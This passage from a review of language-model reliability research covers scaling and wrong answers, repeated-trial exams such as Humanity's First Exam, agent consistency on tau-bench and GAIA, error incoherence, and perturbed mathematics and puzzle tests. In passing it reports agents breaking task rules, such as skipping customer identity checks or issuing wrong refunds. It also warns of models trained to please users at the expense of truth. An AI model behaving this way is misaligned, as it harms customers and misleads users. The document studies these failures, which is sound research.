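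Lu and colleagues conclude that the supposed emergent abilities are a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. This is convincing for many of the early cases, but a model that can solve a type of problem after seeing five examples still has that capability when it has the examples. The finding matters more for reliability, because it means that whether a model of that generation could do a task depended heavily on how the user asked.

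### More right answers and more wrong ones

An increase in correct answers doesn't show how the remaining responses changed. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied this in 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, all released between 2020 and 2023. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, answered geography and science questions, and did information-handling tasks such as putting a patient's medicines in alphabetical order. Each task had 15 natural wordings. The researchers also asked people how hard they expected the questions to be, and sorted the models' responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals, hedges and text that didn't address the question.

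The later models in each family answered more questions correctly, but they also avoided far fewer, and they gave wrong answers to many of the questions they no longer avoided. Suppose a model answers 20 out of 100 questions correctly, avoids 60 and gets 20 wrong. If its successor gets 50 right, avoids 10 and gets 40 wrong, it is much more capable but makes twice as many errors.

Nine of the LLaMA and BLOOM models came in two versions with the same pretraining, one raw and one with further training to follow instructions or hold a conversation. This let Zhou and colleagues partly separate the effect of scale from the effect of further training. Further training greatly reduced avoidance and increased wrong answers. But wrong answers also became considerably more common with scale among the raw models, so further training can't be the only cause.

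The models didn't become dependable on easy questions first. The one clear exception was GPT-4 on science, which was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions of any task, after adjusting the science scores for lucky guesses. The models also didn't generally avoid hard questions more than easy ones. In a separate experiment, people who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones.

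The paper's title slightly overstates its results. Models with further training were more reliable in one respect, giving more consistent answers across different wordings, but it became harder for users to tell when a model would fail. These models also avoided fewer questions, though some of the earlier avoidance was not caution, because raw models often continued a prompt with irrelevant text. Even so, users can more easily recognize irrelevant text as a failure to answer than a plausible wrong answer.

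Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. They later collected dozens of examples of the same problems in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hand-picked examples can't show how often the problems occur. In the SimpleQA results described earlier, GPT-5-mini left most of the questions unanswered, which suggests that low avoidance isn't inevitable. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found that larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings.

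### Scale and method in current models

It is hard to isolate the effect of scale by comparing recent models, because developers have changed so much else. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train. PaLM took $2.5\times10^{24}$ in 2022, so most of these far more capable models used less than forty times as much computation. Even so, Kaplan considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

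Measurements of pretraining loss show the effect of later training more directly. Kaplan's article compares loss with a capability index that Anthropic uses, and the Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists some of the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

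GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Du and colleagues' rule that models with the same loss perform alike therefore fails when their later training differs. They tested models straight after pretraining, when the rule was more likely to hold.

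In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most methods other than pretraining harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict data. The article gives the loss of OpenAI's models on code that they didn't see in training, which *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists as about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Since the loss is an average of negative log probabilities, these values correspond to typical probabilities of about 40% and 47% for the correct next token. A seemingly small improvement in prediction accompanied a very large change in what the models could do.

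Pretraining loss has not fallen steadily. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and infers that almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This is a good argument for calling them emergent, even if each developed smoothly.

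A falling loss doesn't show the effect of scale alone, since better data and algorithms also lower it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation, which would help show how much of the fall came from using more computation.

The timing of progress also suggests that training methods made a large difference. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that this change came from OpenAI's models, and that progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. The blogger suggests that each company's progress accelerated when it adopted large-scale reinforcement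 learning for reasoning. Growth in scale alone would not easily explain this pattern, but two companies are a small sample, and AI assistance with programming is another possible cause of the later speed-up.

### What a study would need to isolate scale

A cleaner experiment would pretrain models of different sizes with the same architecture and the same kind of data, then give a copy of each the same further training. The BLOOM models in Zhou and colleagues' study come close to this design, with six sizes from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, each with and without further training. That training consisted of imitating examples for many tasks, so the results don't establish what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards would do at each size.

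With reinforcement learning, even "the same later training" is hard to define. If every model practises on the same problems, a small one may solve almost none and receive hardly any reward, while a large one solves most and has little left to learn. If researchers instead match the difficulty to each model, the training data differ. Reinforcement learning also uses computation, so doing more of it both increases scale and changes the method. A study would have to vary the computation for pretraining and for reinforcement learning separately.

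The contributions of scale and algorithms to progress may be hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses algorithms whose benefit grows with computation. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of $10^{20}$ operations and by a factor of 4 in one of $10^{25}$. If real methods behave like this, progress can't be divided into fixed shares for scale and algorithms. Researchers would need to test old and new methods at several sizes, and results from small models might not carry over to large ones.

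To measure reliability, researchers would also have to ask a model each question many times and in several wordings, and record abstentions separately from errors. A full comparison at the largest scales would require repeating some of the most expensive training runs with outdated methods, which developers have little commercial reason to do.

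## Tests that repeat the same task

Testing a finished model many times is much cheaper than training new models for comparison. Three research teams published such tests in 2026. One team used elementary questions, another gave agents tasks, and the third used standard benchmarks to study how much of a model's error is random.

### Sixteen answers to an easy question

Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam (HFE) on 24 November 2026 to measure how often models fail at tasks most people find easy. One task is to name, in order, the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign in a picture. Another is to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

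Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts, 316 with an image and 228 with only text. They test 20 basic abilities, such as counting, simple arithmetic and following a formatting rule. The prompts are grouped into 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. The researchers ran each prompt six times without giving the models web search or a way to run code.

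The main score, family pass^4, is the share of families in which a model gets all sixteen answers right (four attempts at each of four prompts). Family pass@4 is the share of families the model solves at least once. The Family Reliability Gap is the difference between the two scores. These scores build on the pass^k measure from *τ-bench*.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on single attempts and had a family pass@4 of 100%, but they averaged 85.8% when every attempt had to succeed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on the stricter score. On the stricter score, Faisal reports 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model.

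If Astra had the same 0.978 chance of success on every prompt and its attempts were independent, it would get all sixteen answers right only 70% of the time. Its actual score is much higher, so its errors must cluster in certain families. GPT-6 Astra's results on business tasks, described earlier, had the same pattern.

The exact ranking is less certain than it appears from these figures. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the team calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole families of prompts, which accounts for similarities within each family. With only 136 families, a score near 92% has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points either way.

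Most of the failures also have little to do with reasoning. Visual perception errors make up 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the prompts include an image. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounts for 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounting objects for another 23%. A model that counts four mugs when there are five may reason validly from that count and still give the wrong total. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual errors than with errors on text and symbols, which suggests that faulty inference wasn't the main problem.

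### How the choice of questions affects the scores

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models get wrong, so these scores are not error rates on easy questions in general. They began with social media posts about elementary mistakes by AI, sorted the mistakes into 23 narrow abilities, and wrote new seed questions for each. In May and June 2026, they tested the seeds on five models: two versions of Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They kept a seed only if at least one model got it wrong at least once in four attempts and reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd for such a capable model.

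The panel had twenty chances to fail each question. If every model had a 0.9 chance of success on each attempt, the question would pass the filter 88% of the time, compared with 2% if the chance were 0.999. The exam therefore contains a much higher share of troublesome questions than a random sample of easy ones would. Suppose that one easy question in fifty passes the filter, and that a model gets 3% of those wrong and the rest of the easy questions right. Its error rate on all easy questions would be 0.06%.

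The filter also disadvantages the panel's own models relative to others, since some questions were included only because those models happened to get them wrong. The filter still suits the exam's purpose, because the best models might make so few mistakes on randomly chosen easy questions that testers would need a huge number of prompts to compare them.

People sometimes get the "easy" questions wrong. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top five models. This figure doesn't show how often one person would get all sixteen answers in a family right. The exam is good evidence that current models are inconsistent, but it doesn't establish that people are more reliable.

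### Agents on the same job five times

Kelly and colleagues limited their exam to questions that a model could answer in a single reply, so that the results would depend on the model and not on the software around it. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents, whose tasks take many steps and involve other programs. They used 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

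One of their two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and combine what it finds. The other is the airline part of *τ-bench*, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and then changes bookings or issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also tested the agents with five paraphrases of each task, injected faults such as failed logins, and changes to the data format. After each task, the agent rated its confidence. The table gives the main formula for each of the four dimensions of reliability.

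| Dimension | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome | Average of $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the success rate on a task |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives a change in conditions | Accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | How close confidence is to the outcome | 1 minus the average of $(c-y)^2$, where $c$ is confidence and $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
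| Safety | How rarely and how mildly the agent breaks rules | 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity |

The full consistency score also covers how much an agent's actions and costs vary between runs. An overall score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues left out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% could still have a good average.

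Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on *τ-bench* and hardly any on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke far fewer rules on *τ-bench*, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. Charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation. But outcome consistency stayed low, and even the latest models didn't reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action from one run to the next but took them in a different order.

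Discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, improved on *τ-bench* but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. The team paired each successful task with each failed one and calculated the fraction of pairs in which the agent had been more confident about the success. Random confidence ratings would score about 0.5.

Some of the agents' apparent overconfidence came from faulty answer keys in *τ-bench*, which marked correct solutions as wrong. When the team removed the 24 faulty tasks, calibration scores rose markedly, but consistency didn't reliably improve. Faulty answer keys are therefore unlikely to explain the low consistency.

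### The effect of rewording a request

Most agents coped well with injected faults and changed data formats, but many did worse when Rabanser and colleagues merely reworded the instructions, which the researchers found counterintuitive. In their example, a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Sensitivity to wording varied widely between models, and the latest ones generally showed modest improvements.

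The robustness formula may miss part of the problem because it compares only total accuracy. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks in the original wording. With new wording, it fails 15 of those and solves 15 it had previously failed. Its accuracy is still 80%, so it gets a perfect score of 1, although the wording changed the outcome of 30 tasks. HFE's family score would reflect such changes, since it requires success on every variation. A robust agent could also appear fragile if GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, left out a necessary detail. Researchers look for a similar weakness in reasoning by altering the names and numbers in mathematics problems.

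### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

The consistency results may understate the progress of newer models, because an agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score. If an old agent fails a task in all five runs and its successor succeeds in four of them, the score falls from 1 to 0.36, even though the successor is far more useful. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and they suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Smaller models may also score well on consistency because they fail the hardest tasks every time.

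The settings may also have put newer models at a disadvantage. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, to zero where they could, including for the oldest models in the study. Reasoning models don't let users adjust it, so they ran at their default settings. Even so, they were generally more reliable than the other models, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

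Rabanser and colleagues argue that better capability doesn't automatically bring better reliability, and that developers need to measure and train for reliability separately. A sceptic might object that an agent capable enough to always succeed would also be perfectly consistent. But the uneven progress supports the researchers, since calibration and rule compliance improved much more than consistency did as accuracy rose. They suspect that developers deliberately trained for calibration and rule compliance, but the companies don't publish enough about their methods to confirm this.

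The objection is correct as accuracy approaches 100%. An agent whose average success rate is $a$ must have an outcome consistency of at least $(2a-1)^2$, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. This minimum is 0.96 at a success rate of 99%, 0.64 at 90%, and only 0.04 at 60%, so agents that often fail can be very erratic. High accuracy does not guarantee good discrimination, however. An agent that fails one task in a hundred may be just as confident about that task as about the rest, and the user won't know which result to check.

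### Systematic and random errors

Outcome consistency and family pass^4 depend only on whether each attempt succeeds, so they cannot distinguish a model that repeats the same wrong answer from one that gives a different wrong answer each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues measured this difference in *The Hot Mess of AI* to learn whether advanced AI would be more likely to fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically.

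They split a model's error on a question into bias, which is the error of its average answer, and variance, which is how widely its answers scatter around that average:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

"Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. The table shows three imaginary models that each answer the same question four times. The correct answer is 10, and the error is the average squared distance from it.

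| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 9, 11, 9, 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two models have the same error for opposite reasons. The third has a quarter of the first model's error but is completely incoherent, so a model can become both more accurate and more incoherent.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all older than the best models in HFE. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included GPQA, a set of difficult science questions; MMLU, a set of exam questions; and SWE-bench, in which agents fix software bugs. For multiple-choice questions, their main measure used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between probabilities instead of squared distances, but both led to similar conclusions.

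The researchers found that a model's errors were more incoherent on questions it reasoned about for longer. Reasoning length partly reflects difficulty, so they also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate as the shorter ones.

This doesn't establish that longer reasoning makes a model erratic. A model may write more because it has started badly or can't settle on an answer. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They think a larger budget probably helps a model go back and correct its mistakes.

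### Larger models and harder questions

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, their remaining errors were less incoherent. On the hardest ones, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although this trend was noisy. Bias fell faster than variance on these hard questions, so a growing share of the error was random.

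Small transformers trained from scratch showed a similar pattern. Each model learned to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models got larger, the bias in where they ended up fell much faster than the variance. The models seemed to learn the correct goal sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it without drifting.

Incoherence on hard questions should rise somewhat as a model starts to solve them. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and otherwise always picks the same wrong option. Using squared distances between probabilities, its error is $2(1-p)$ and its variance is $2p(1-p)$, so its incoherence (variance divided by error) is $p$. If a smaller model never solves a question and a larger one solves it 40% of the time, incoherence rises from 0 to 0.4. On easy questions, incoherence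 can fall because a large model no longer makes occasional mistakes and errs only where it consistently gives the same wrong answer.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherence, and that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results on reasoning length support the first claim better than the second. They could measure bias only on tasks with a known right answer, and they believe the training objectives for those tasks were sound. They warn that bias could dominate as models become more capable if developers reward the wrong thing. For example, a model that learned to please its users at the expense of the truth could be consistently wrong.

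### What combining several attempts changes

Combining several attempts, called ensembling, partly cancels out random errors. Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini answer each GPQA question 320 times and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the example above, averaging four independent answers would reduce the expected error from 4 to 1 for the model that is equally likely to say 8 or 12, but would not change it for the model that always says 12.

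Majority voting has a similar limit. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, the majority of three independent answers is right 65% of the time. If it gets the question right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. As the number of votes grows, these figures approach 100% and 0%. Voting makes the answers more consistent in both cases, but it makes them more accurate only if the model is already right more often than not. It also hides how much the attempts disagreed, which would be a useful warning sign, from a user who sees only the final vote.

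Using several agents doesn't ensure independence either. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) discusses experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. Two independent checkers that each miss 10% of errors would both miss the same error only 1% of the time, but this could rise to nearly 10% if they share a misconception. Ensembling is also often impractical for agents that act in the world, since an agent that has already issued a refund can't undo it to average its decision with those of other agents.

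### Whether the gap is closing

According to all three studies, higher average accuracy doesn't necessarily make a model's behaviour more consistent, but their scores can still move in opposite directions. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores zero on HFE, but has perfect outcome consistency by Rabanser and colleagues' measure and zero incoherence by Hägele and colleagues'. A successor that gets the question right half the time is more capable but scores worse on the last two measures. Its family pass^4 score barely changes, because sixteen right answers in a row are still very unlikely. That score would rise sharply only as the success rate approached 100%.

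The best models seem to be closing the gap on elementary questions. The Family Reliability Gap ranges from 80.1 to 7.6 percentage points across the 18 models, and nearly all of the difference comes from family pass^4. Family pass@4 is at least 98.5% for all 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that Kelly and colleagues plot. But this compares models at a single date, and some of the weaker ones are fast, cheap models rather than old ones.

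Only Rabanser and colleagues followed reliability over time, and they found little improvement in consistency despite large gains in accuracy. They suggest that agents improved more on *τ-bench* than on GAIA because the tasks in *τ-bench* are more structured and leave fewer ways to fail. Results on the business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* suggest that the gap is wider on long tasks. The gap is probably closing faster on short questions with clear answers than on open-ended work.

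A firmer answer would require testers to give successive models the same tasks many times and count only consistent success. HFE could serve as such a test if its questions stayed fixed, and its developers have kept 432 of the 544 prompts private so that models can't train on them. However, they are running a public competition for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and winning entries may shape later versions of the exam. If new questions replace old ones, scores from different versions won't be directly comparable, and each version will contain questions chosen because models at the time got them wrong.

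Pan and colleagues add that evidence of reliability applies only to the system tested. They recommend retesting the affected parts after any change to the model, its instructions or its tools. Their standard for reasoning is also stricter than any of these scores, because it counts a right answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure. A model could therefore get all sixteen answers right in every HFE family and still not meet it. Under the same standard, a system that notices a gap in its reasoning and declines to answer has behaved reliably.

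## Puzzles and altered problems of controlled difficulty

Repeating a test measures how often a model fails but doesn't explain why. A pupil who gets most multiplications right may have learned long multiplication, or may have memorised common products and guess the rest. A teacher can find out by setting unfamiliar problems. Researchers test language models in much the same way, by changing a problem's names, numbers or irrelevant details while keeping its logic, or by adding steps while keeping the rules. If a model follows a general procedure, new names shouldn't matter, and longer problems should only give it more chances to make a mistake. If it matches each problem to similar ones in its training data, it should do well on problems close to those examples and fail on more distant ones.

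### Multiplication beyond the practised range

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication and two kinds of puzzle. In Einstein's puzzle, clues determine who lives in which house and who keeps which pet. In the other, the model had to pick numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two that were next to each other. Accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero as the problems grew. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%.

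To test whether the models lacked practice, the team trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. Training on written-out steps had the same result, as did a $50,000 training run that continued long after accuracy on the practised sizes had levelled off.

Some wrong answers were partly right, because the models had learned shortcuts for the first and last digits. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so 347 × 256 must end in 2 because 7 × 6 is 42. A similar shortcut often gives the first digit. Using both, the models could write a product that was right at each end and wrong in the middle. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models matched fragments of calculations from their training data and hadn't learned the general method. They also found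 that the calculations behind correct answers appeared more often in the training data than those behind wrong answers.

This is strong evidence about GPT-3, but Dziri and colleagues also suggested that writing out steps can't overcome the basic difficulty of producing text one token at a time. The theorems on reasoning traces described earlier make that doubtful, and later models trained with reinforcement learning have carried out much longer calculations.

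### School problems with new names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models. They also wrote harder versions with one or two added clauses, and versions with a sentence irrelevant to the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

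| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-trained) | 87 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers in the questions lowered scores more than changing the names. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, possibly because some of the original questions had leaked into their training data. But a score of 87% on 100 questions has a margin of error of almost seven points either way. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drop isn't statistically significant under the assumptions of their critics, Ivanova and colleagues.

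In GSM-Symbolic, Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores across the 50 versions of the test were more than 12 points apart. A model with an independent 0.79 chance of answering each question correctly would usually show a wider gap, so this one isn't a sign of unusual fragility. It does rule out the possibility that the model always solves some templates and always fails the rest, since its score would then be the same on every version.

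The added clauses make a problem harder, so a lower score there doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks a method. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. The first added clause lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which brings the cost to $24. The second takes 25% off any bill above $10, which brings it to $18. Each clause adds another chance to make a mistake, though o1-preview handled both.

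### Sentences that don't matter

The irrelevant sentences caused the largest drops. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Most models did no better when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the distracting sentence.

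Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as evidence of pattern matching. The models certainly failed, but they failed in how they read the question. If the small kiwis didn't count, the later steps would be correct and 185 would be the right answer. People also expect each sentence in a mathematics problem to be there for a reason, and a few of the test questions are ambiguous. One asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each. Some errors can't be explained this way. Asked what Liam should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year, o1-preview took 10% off the current prices and answered $261.90, when the correct total was $291.

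Several 2026 studies returned to these templates. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) found that the effect of changing names and numbers disappeared for five models under every prompt format tested. The study covered only older open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, but GPT-4o had already shown almost no drop in performance in 2024. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, each at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. The stronger models handled most changes of format and wording but did badly on questions with an impossible premise, such as how many apples remain after someone eats seven out of five. The correct response to these questions is to point out the problem.

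Letting a model write code doesn't fix this kind of error. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), a method in which the model writes a short Python program to do the arithmetic was the least robust of those compared. Current models can usually do school arithmetic without help, and if a model wrongly decides to subtract the five small kiwis, its program will still subtract them.

Published templates can also leak into training data. *GSM-SEM* (2026) therefore generates fresh variants that change a problem's meaning but keep its answer, so they don't need a new answer key. *LPDS* (2026) extends the lists of names and objects that can fill the original templates and varies the difficulty without changing the logic.

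### Puzzles that grow

Puzzles give researchers finer control over difficulty than word problems do, and a simple program can check every move. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping:** make a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones change places by sliding and jumping, without moving backwards.
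- **River Crossing:** take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and the "thinking" version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with counterparts that answered without a long reasoning trace. On easy puzzles, the counterparts did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models had a clear advantage. On hard puzzles, both kinds of model scored zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse came at about eight disks.

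The reasoning models wrote longer traces as the puzzles got harder, but near the point of collapse their traces became shorter, even though most were far below the 64,000-token limit. OpenAI's o3-mini showed the sharpest decline. Supplying the solution method in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping barely changed the point of collapse. Claude also made some early mistakes. In the Tower of Hanoi, it could make over 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong within 50 with twelve. In a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves, it went wrong by the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing examples are rarer on the web. They concluded that current approaches might be facing fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

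### How long a Tower of Hanoi solution is

To move $n$ disks, a player first moves the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk to its destination, and finally moves the $n-1$ disks on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the number of moves, then

$$M(n) = 2M(n-1)+1, \qquad M(1)=1,$$

which gives $M(n)=2^n-1$. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, although the rule for choosing the next move stays just as simple.

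This growth is central to the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). The AI model Claude Opus wrote most of the paper. Lawsen estimates that a model needs about ten tokens to write down a move. The table uses that estimate and adds the chance of a perfect solution for two hypothetical models, one that gets each move right 99% of the time and one that does so 99.9% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and never corrected.

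| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Perfect solution at 99% per move | Perfect solution at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Either model's performance would appear to collapse when plotted against the number of disks, although neither model gets worse at choosing a move.

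### Objections to the puzzle experiments

Lawsen's first objection is that a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens can't write out a solution for much more than twelve disks. Some models stopped partway and wrote that this was to avoid making the answer too long. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that models chose to stop early. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first illegal move in an eight-disk puzzle usually came around move 40 or 50, when a model had written only a few hundred tokens of its answer. They still removed puzzles with more than twelve disks from the revised paper.

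The complaint about River Crossing was more damaging. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but the original study counted these cases as failures. The revised paper leaves them out. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions. The model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three. More people don't necessarily make the puzzle harder, since a larger boat allows many solutions.

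Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate the success rate precisely. Shojaee and colleagues answered that programs for such well-known puzzles are probably in the training data, and compared the request to a student asking for software in an exam on integration. A correct program does contain a rule that works for any number of disks, but a model that writes one may be recalling a textbook exercise, and it hasn't shown that it can apply the rule itself through all 32,767 moves.

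### What remains of the finding

The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi was real for the models tested. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, which removed most of the pressure on output length, but the model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress. Random token choice doesn't explain the failures either, since DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles at its usual temperature and practically none at temperature zero.

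Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have made more mistakes per move with a taller tower, perhaps because it had more disks to keep track of. If half of all eight-disk attempts go wrong by move 50, a constant error rate would spoil about 35% of five-disk attempts, but the model solved those almost every time.

The result with supplied methods is less convincing for Checker Jumping than for the Tower of Hanoi. The Hanoi instructions lead straight to the solution, whereas the Checker Jumping instructions require the model to try every legal move and back up from dead ends. Following them by hand could easily take longer than finding the solution another way.

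The fall in reasoning effort seems to depend on the model and the setting. When two copies of Gemini worked together, they kept using many tokens on puzzles they couldn't solve. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive puzzles like those websites use to keep out bots. Stronger models increased their thinking more from the easiest tasks to the hardest. A higher effort setting helped only some of the four models tested that way.

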